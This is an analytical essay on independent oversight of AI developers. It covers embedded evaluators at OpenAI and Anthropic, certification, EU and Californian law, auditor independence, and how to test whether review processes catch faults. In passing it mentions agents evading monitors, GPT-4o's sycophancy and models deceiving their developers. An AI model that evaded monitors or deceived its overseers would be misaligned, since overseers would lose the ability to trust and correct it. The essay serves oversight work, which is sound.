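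The critics are right that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees with them, but he also welcomes the pilot, because OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable questions when nobody was forcing it to. His approval seems fair too, since six weeks with a model's raw reasoning and the company's own tests is more than most outside evaluators have had. The follow-up in 2027 will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than anything it says about the pilot, particularly if Transluce publishes the requests that OpenAI refused.

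### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic promised more and gave METR wider access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, whereas OpenAI's rule about pre-approved employees is close to the opposite.

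Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic decides what falls into each category, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

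The first large assessment after that announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was heavily redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Either the narrow categories are broad in practice, or METR did this work under different terms.

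METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is evidence that it is not only trying to please its host. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, having found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

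However, readers cannot check how METR reached its view because most of the evidence is redacted, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, since METR does not profit from the models, but it gives readers much weaker assurance than being able to follow the argument themselves.

### Reasons for restricting assessors

A company has fair reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Details of a training method could help a rival catch up, and if the method makes models much more capable, publishing it could also increase the danger the assessor came to study. A report explaining how an agent evaded a monitor could help someone else's agent do the same. OpenAI therefore wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should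 test*). A fixed limit on that time, such as 60 days, would stop the company from using a slow repair to delay an embarrassing report.

Assessors can also lose information, so a company that shares its most valuable files with an assessor relies on the assessor's security as well as its honesty. In August 2026, METR disclosed on its list of updates that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

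The rule about confirming employees' statements also has a reasonable purpose. An engineer may be wrong about what another team did, and a published report could present her guess as fact. OpenAI could address this by committing to confirm or correct each statement within, say, five working days. Its control over who may talk to assessors is harder to justify, because Anthropic builds similar models in the same market and lets METR's staff talk to its employees much more freely.

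### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies that do not build advanced models are unlikely to host six researchers for four months. They can more easily pay for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

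A certification body first reads the documents, then uses interviews and samples of records to check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, lists what a certifier of AI management systems must be able to do.

The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model. The standard sets no maximum error rate. If the bank's risk committee knows the loan model works badly for people under 25 and records a decision to accept this, the bank may well keep its certificate. The company also chooses which parts of its business to submit for certification, so a customer should read the scope printed on the certificate before relying on it.

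Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. The fault that switched off some of Anthropic's bioweapon filters began four months later. An audit of a management system does not involve sending dangerous requests through every route into a model, so the certificate did not give customers proof that the filters were on, and the fault does not mean that Schellman did poor work.

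### What European and Californian law require

Certificates and embedded assessors are voluntary. Some of the duties below are compulsory, but they do less to bring in outsiders than one might expect.

| | Article 17 of the EU AI Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies that sign it; its safety chapter is for the most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
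| Main duty | Run a documented quality management system | Write a safety framework, follow it and assign responsibility for risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dates | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Underlying duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same, for breaking the Act itself | $1 million per violation |

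Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reports and record-keeping. It also requires an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Providers can scale these requirements to their size. A bank that builds its own loan model meets most of Article 17 by following EU rules on the internal governance of financial institutions, but it still needs the Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring and serious incidents.

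Outsiders may never examine a provider's quality management system. For most of the standalone high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider itself checks that its quality management system complies and then signs a declaration. For some biometric systems, an independent body must do the check. National authorities can demand the documents, but will probably do so mainly after something has gone wrong. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with Article 17, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for that article.

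The code of practice comes closer to what Schuett recommends. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the owners, and assuring the board that the arrangement works. These responsibilities correspond to a board committee and the three lines. The company also gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception made some sense in 2025, when few evaluators existed, but it will become harder to defend as organisations like METR grow.

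The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements, and the European Commission can fine it if it fails. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, governs its own compliance, and uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework each year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from internal use. None of these rules requires the developer to hire an outside assessor, so a company could comply by stating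 that it uses very few.

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. His November suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on the state's competition and public nuisance laws, so it may not show how a court would read a vague framework. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, and Article 17 of the EU AI Act can't be enforced yet because it doesn't yet apply.

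### Who checks the auditors

The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but Desai, whose firm Schellman is Anthropic's certifier, points out that it does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She also warns about assessors judging controls they helped to design.

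Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Few organisations have both kinds of expertise. METR has the technical kind, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR's work has since become much more ambitious and includes testing how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their internal agents. A company that hires METR as its auditor under the accord would still need someone else to examine its records and governance.

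Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR can meet that standard fairly easily, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is a harder case. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns fees from helping businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has partnered with Anthropic to help them adopt Claude. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the partners who run its AI adoption business would be unlikely to welcome a damning report.

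Assessors find it harder to stay independent when they have few potential customers. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so an assessor that offends one could lose much of its income, and the others may also avoid it if it gets a reputation for harsh reports. It would help if the board's safety committee chose the assessor, and if the company had to explain publicly why it replaced one.

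Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The developers know more about these models than anyone else, and they could agree on standards faster than a legislature could. Shared standards would also make evaluation results comparable. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says they often aren't, because evaluators use inconsistent methods.

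The danger is that the companies would write the rules for judging themselves. American audit firms once had a similar arrangement, in which they reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review within weeks of the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen had approved. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board, supervised by the securities regulator, that inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them.

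An industry body for AI could avoid some of this trouble by giving developers a minority of the votes and publishing its decisions about which assessors qualify. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Whoever supervises the assessors will need to repeat some of their work, just as inspectors of financial auditors re-examine audit files. An embedded assessor's access ends when the project does, so the company would have to keep the models, transcripts and unredacted report for a year or two and let a second team examine them.

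## Testing whether the oversight works

Suppose the bank's review committee examined 100 AI systems last year, approved all of them and kept complete minutes. The directors want to know whether the committee protects anyone.

If 5% of submissions deserved blocking and the committee caught 80% of those, it would block 4% of all submissions. The chance of no blocks in 100 reviews would then be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Either something very unlikely happened or at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

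The committee may catch far fewer bad submissions than the directors hoped. If it caught only 10% of them, the chance of no blocks would be about 61%. But there are also innocent explanations. Teams may withdraw weak proposals after talking informally with a reviewer, triage staff may turn the worst ones away, or the committee may attach conditions instead of refusing. If only 1% of the submissions that reached it deserved blocking, a committee that caught 80% of them would still have a 45% chance of blocking none.

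A record of no refusals fits a careless review committee about as well as one that teams take seriously enough to change or withdraw weak proposals before the formal meeting. Directors can tell the two apart by asking to see withdrawn drafts, early advice and conditions attached to approvals. A committee that does its work before the meeting should be able to name proposals that changed because of it.

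### Six measures and how they go wrong

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that mattered | Share of reviews that stopped or changed something | It falls when teams submit better proposals | Attach a trivial condition to every approval |
| Time from warning to decision | Hours from the first report to a recorded decision by someone who can act | A quick dismissal scores as well as a quick investigation | Log the warning only when it reaches a manager |
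| Overrides and their outcomes | Number of blocking findings that managers overruled, and what happened next | A reckless decision can turn out well | Persuade reviewers to drop the objection first |
| Faults found after approval | Serious faults per 100 approved systems within a year | It rises when monitoring improves | Stop looking, or call the fault a user error |
| Overdue corrections | Share of corrections past their original date, by severity | Fifty small repairs can hide one dangerous delay | Move the date, or close the item untested |
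| Reviewer workload | Reviews per person, and hours spent on each | An average hides the hard case that got an hour | Give work to volunteers whose hours nobody counts |

The choice of starting point can completely change a measure of how quickly an organisation responds. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its hacking tests continue would have scored well for speed. But the company took more than five weeks to act if the count starts from the first sighting of the agents' message board in late May.

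Organisations also need to track the outcomes of many overrides before judging whether the reviewers were right. If reviewers object to releases that each carry a 10% risk of serious harm, and managers overrule them ten times, there is a 35% chance that none of the releases causes serious harm. The managers may then conclude that the reviewers worry too much, although the reviewers were right about the risk every time.

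Several measures together are harder to game than one. A committee can add trivial conditions to raise the share of its reviews that count as having made a difference, but this won't reduce the number of faults found after approval. For the same reason, a company should not tie a reviewer's bonus to any one of these figures.

### Planting faults

A company can estimate the share of faults that reviewers miss by planting known ones. None of the six measures gives this share, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Someone outside the review team prepares submissions that each contain a serious fault, such as test data that overlaps with the training data, and mixes them with real ones over several months. Reviewers know such tests happen but not which submissions are tests. One person keeps the list of planted faults and makes sure none goes live. The test also needs sound submissions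 for comparison, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. That interval is too wide to tell whether they catch about half of such faults or most of them. If they catch 17 of 20 the following year, chance could easily account for the difference. If they caught 56 of 80, the estimate would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 59% to 79%.

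The estimated catch rate can also be used to work out how many faults the review team missed in real submissions. Suppose the same reviewers found 35 serious faults during the year. At a catch rate of 70%, there were about 50 in total, so they missed about 15. The wider interval gives a range of 6 to 38 missed faults. If users and monitors have since found three of these, there are probably others in systems that people are using now.

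This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Real faults are probably harder to find, because testers can only plant faults they have thought of. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, a tester at OpenAI would have been unlikely to plant sycophancy. Reconstructing submissions from other companies' incidents would help, because those include faults that surprised somebody.

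The same method can test other parts of the process. An auditor can send a realistic warning through the staff hotline, or call an unannounced shutdown drill, and time the response.

### Auditing as a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, examined the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He argued that auditing can become a ritual of verification. Politicians and the public want proof that an organisation is under control, but checking its work is expensive and needs expertise, so auditors check its system of controls instead. The organisation then arranges its work to leave records that auditors can examine, and staff put effort into the records. A clean report reassures people whether or not the work has improved, and when something goes wrong, the usual response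 is to ask for more auditing.

A bank could easily validate every model without anyone having to ask whether validation ever led to a change in one. Its validators write sixty pages on each model, its internal auditors confirm that each report exists and has the right signatures, and its directors learn that the bank has validated every model.

Power explains how checking can become a formality, but not how often it does. A company can plant faults to find out whether this has happened to its own reviews. Suppose ten of the 20 faults were gaps in the paperwork and ten were errors of substance. If reviewers caught all ten gaps and only four of the errors, the total would still be 14, but the company would have the kind of review that Power describes.

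Power has since developed the argument in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), where he asks why auditing keeps growing when so many people criticise it. His answer is that producing an audit trail shapes people so that they become disposed to keep producing one. He also accepts that auditing is not inherently harmful and "may be value-enhancing". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he presents this model as a reply to his critics and a starting point for studying what happens inside organisations.

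The legal scholar Andrew Selbst defends imperfect records on different grounds in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which discusses laws that would make developers assess a system's social effects before using it. He expects the profit motive and fear of liability to hinder honest early reflection, at least at first. But the assessments also create documents that others can later use to hold the developer to account and write better policy. According to the abstract, that second purpose "does not require full compliance to be successful".

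The Hugging Face incident supports Selbst's view, because outsiders know about the decision of 27 June only from OpenAI's own records. But an incomplete record can still show who knew what.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, describe a team that filled in its responsible AI (RAI) assessment templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. Those templates would mislead an investigator who trusted them into believing the team had thought about harm before building the system. Selbst's defence therefore depends on records made at the time. An auditor can check when a document was written by comparing its edit history with the date of the decision it supposedly informed.

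Outsiders usually see only a company's public statements. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) sets out rules for classifying what annual reports disclose about AI. A passage counts as substantive only if it describes both a specific way that harm could arise and a concrete response. "We monitor" does not count as a response, and a sentence about having AI governance is boilerplate unless it names something like a mandatory audit or a committee with a defined scope. The rules also count numbers as strong evidence, which is too generous for the number of audits, because a bank that reports 450 audits has not shown that they were effective.

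### What responsible-AI staff described, 2019 to 2022

Early studies of the people who do this work found that most of them relied on persuasion. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs. The organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or under legal pressure. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics, because product teams measured success in clicks and new users. At a workshop the researchers held afterwards, several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could overrule.

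*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Product teams were generally friendly, but the ethics staff could not require a change before a launch. Colleagues often consulted them after a model had been trained, when acting on any serious suggestion meant missing a deadline. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three managers in three months.

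One director told the researchers he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. A count of referrals to the fairness team would have made his products look trouble-free.

Both studies recruited interviewees partly through personal recommendations, and Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to recruit 25. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and those with the most serious stories may have been the least free to do so. Neither study can establish how common these problems were.

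Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented. The figure doesn't measure what share of recommendations clients rejected, because it counts an auditor whose client rejected one suggestion in fifty the same as one whose client ignored everything.

### Authority, staffing and incentives since then

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Responsible AI work has become more professional, with studies since 2023 describing more specialist jobs and more routine fairness tests, and some companies now including documentation in staff performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies still report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are understaffed, and the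 remaining staff describe burnout and rushed, superficial tests.

Those 120 studies are not 120 independent measurements. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, only nine included participants from Asia, and two used controlled experiments. They most often covered fairness testing, explaining models and documentation, so they provide less evidence about the teams that check advanced models for catastrophic risks.

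Newer evidence suggests that people in different jobs each think someone else has the authority to decide. The ethics staff in Ali's study saw product managers as the people with power. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that leaders had set, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One trusted that "my colleagues have already approved this". A company can check for this gap by asking ethics staff and product managers separately who could have stopped the last release.

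In the survey by Smith and colleagues, only 25% of respondents had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had tested one by attacking it. Most (77%) said it was unclear what responsibility meant when using generative AI, and 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using it responsibly. One interviewee said promotions depended on shipping products.

People whose employers had a generative AI policy had about 14 times the odds of doing such attack testing. The difference in probability is smaller. If 10% of people without a policy did the testing, those odds would mean that about 60% of people with one did, or six times the share. Each person reported both the policy and the testing at a single point in time. A policy may lead to testing, but a company that already tests its models is also more likely to write a policy.

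Staffing figures come mainly from the related field of privacy. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, a 2024 survey by an association of privacy professionals, 80% of respondents had received extra duties. For 68% of those, or more than half of all respondents, the duties included AI governance. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and governance staff, surveyed over 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median privacy team of five, down from eight a year earlier. If the same pattern holds among people who review AI, there are fewer of them and they have more duties. At one start-up described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), seven of eight workshop participants agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources.

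Nahar and colleagues found that a well-designed process can fail because staff pay it little attention. They observed about 22 hours of meetings at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation had a governance team, templates and training, but data scientists skipped the sections on fairness, and project meetings barely covered the subject. The researchers then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, mostly people with no special interest in responsible AI. Some read surprising AI-written stories about harm that their own products might cause. They spent ten times as long looking for harms as people who read ordinary stories, and found more kinds. The researchers did not follow the products to see whether they became safer.

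*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that even outsiders working inside AI companies lack authority. It says bank supervision works because the bank does not control the supervisor's pay, everyone knows the steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor can freeze a product as a last resort. It argues that an evaluator with a desk and the right to publish has none of these advantages. The paper overstates the problem with pay, since METR investigated OpenAI's agents without a fee, but it is right that evaluators lack the power to stop things. An evaluator without that power should be judged by whether the people who have it act on the findings.

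### Whether oversight reduces harm

There is very little good evidence from AI companies on whether oversight works. Studies of review boards mostly record what participants thought of them, and SaferAI's scores measure written commitments. Older industries have better data, but the results are mixed.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist, which makes the team stop and confirm basic facts, at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Ontario later required its hospitals to use such checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared death rates before and after the change at 101 of those hospitals and found a drop from 0.71% to 0.65%, which chance could explain. The hospitals had reported almost perfect compliance. The first eight hospitals may have been more committed to using the checklist, or other improvements may have helped them.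 Either way, proof that staff completed a check is weak evidence that the check protected anyone.

Aviation has trained crews for decades to question one another, including their captains. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 evaluations of this training. Crews liked it, learned from it and generally behaved differently afterwards, but the review could not establish that it prevented accidents. This is very difficult to establish because accidents are rare. Suppose an airline has one accident every five years on average, and training halves the rate. The chance of a decade without accidents would rise from 14% to 37%, so a clean decade would prove little about the training. A company trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has a more severe version of the same problem.

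*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, including how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. This supports giving risk officers more power, but a cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless lending, in which case the board's caution could explain the better results.

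Selecting riskier systems for full review can also make good oversight look harmful. Suppose a company fully reviews 50 high-risk systems, of which five cause incidents, and lightly checks 500 low-risk systems, of which ten do. The incident rate is 10% for the fully reviewed systems and 2% for the rest. If ten of the high-risk systems would have caused incidents without full review, the review halved the number of incidents among them, but comparing the two groups makes it look as if full review increases incidents.

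Reporting causes similar confusion, since an organisation that looks harder for problems finds more of them. Past events may also influence people's answers. In IAPP's privacy survey, respondents with less confidence in their organisation's compliance were more likely to work somewhere that had suffered a data breach. Poor compliance may have led to the breach, or the breach may have reduced their confidence. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) nevertheless suggests that hiring and empowering senior managers "leads to fewer issues using AI". Companies that can afford such managers differ from others in many ways, and IAPP produced the full report with Credo AI, which sells governance software.

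The most convincing study comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly selected some factories for a different arrangement, in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the factories were selected at random, the result cannot be explained by more cautious managers choosing the new arrangement. This is good evidence for paying AI auditors independently and rechecking their work, although it is far easier to remeasure smoke than to check whether a model deceives its developers.

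An AI company could run a similar experiment on its own reviews. It would fully review every high-risk system but randomly assign medium-risk systems to full or light review. Six months later, one independent team would search both groups equally hard for faults. If 10% of the lightly reviewed systems and 5% of the fully reviewed ones had serious faults, the company would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations have that many, but Microsoft, which does thousands of pre-release reviews a year, may well have enough.
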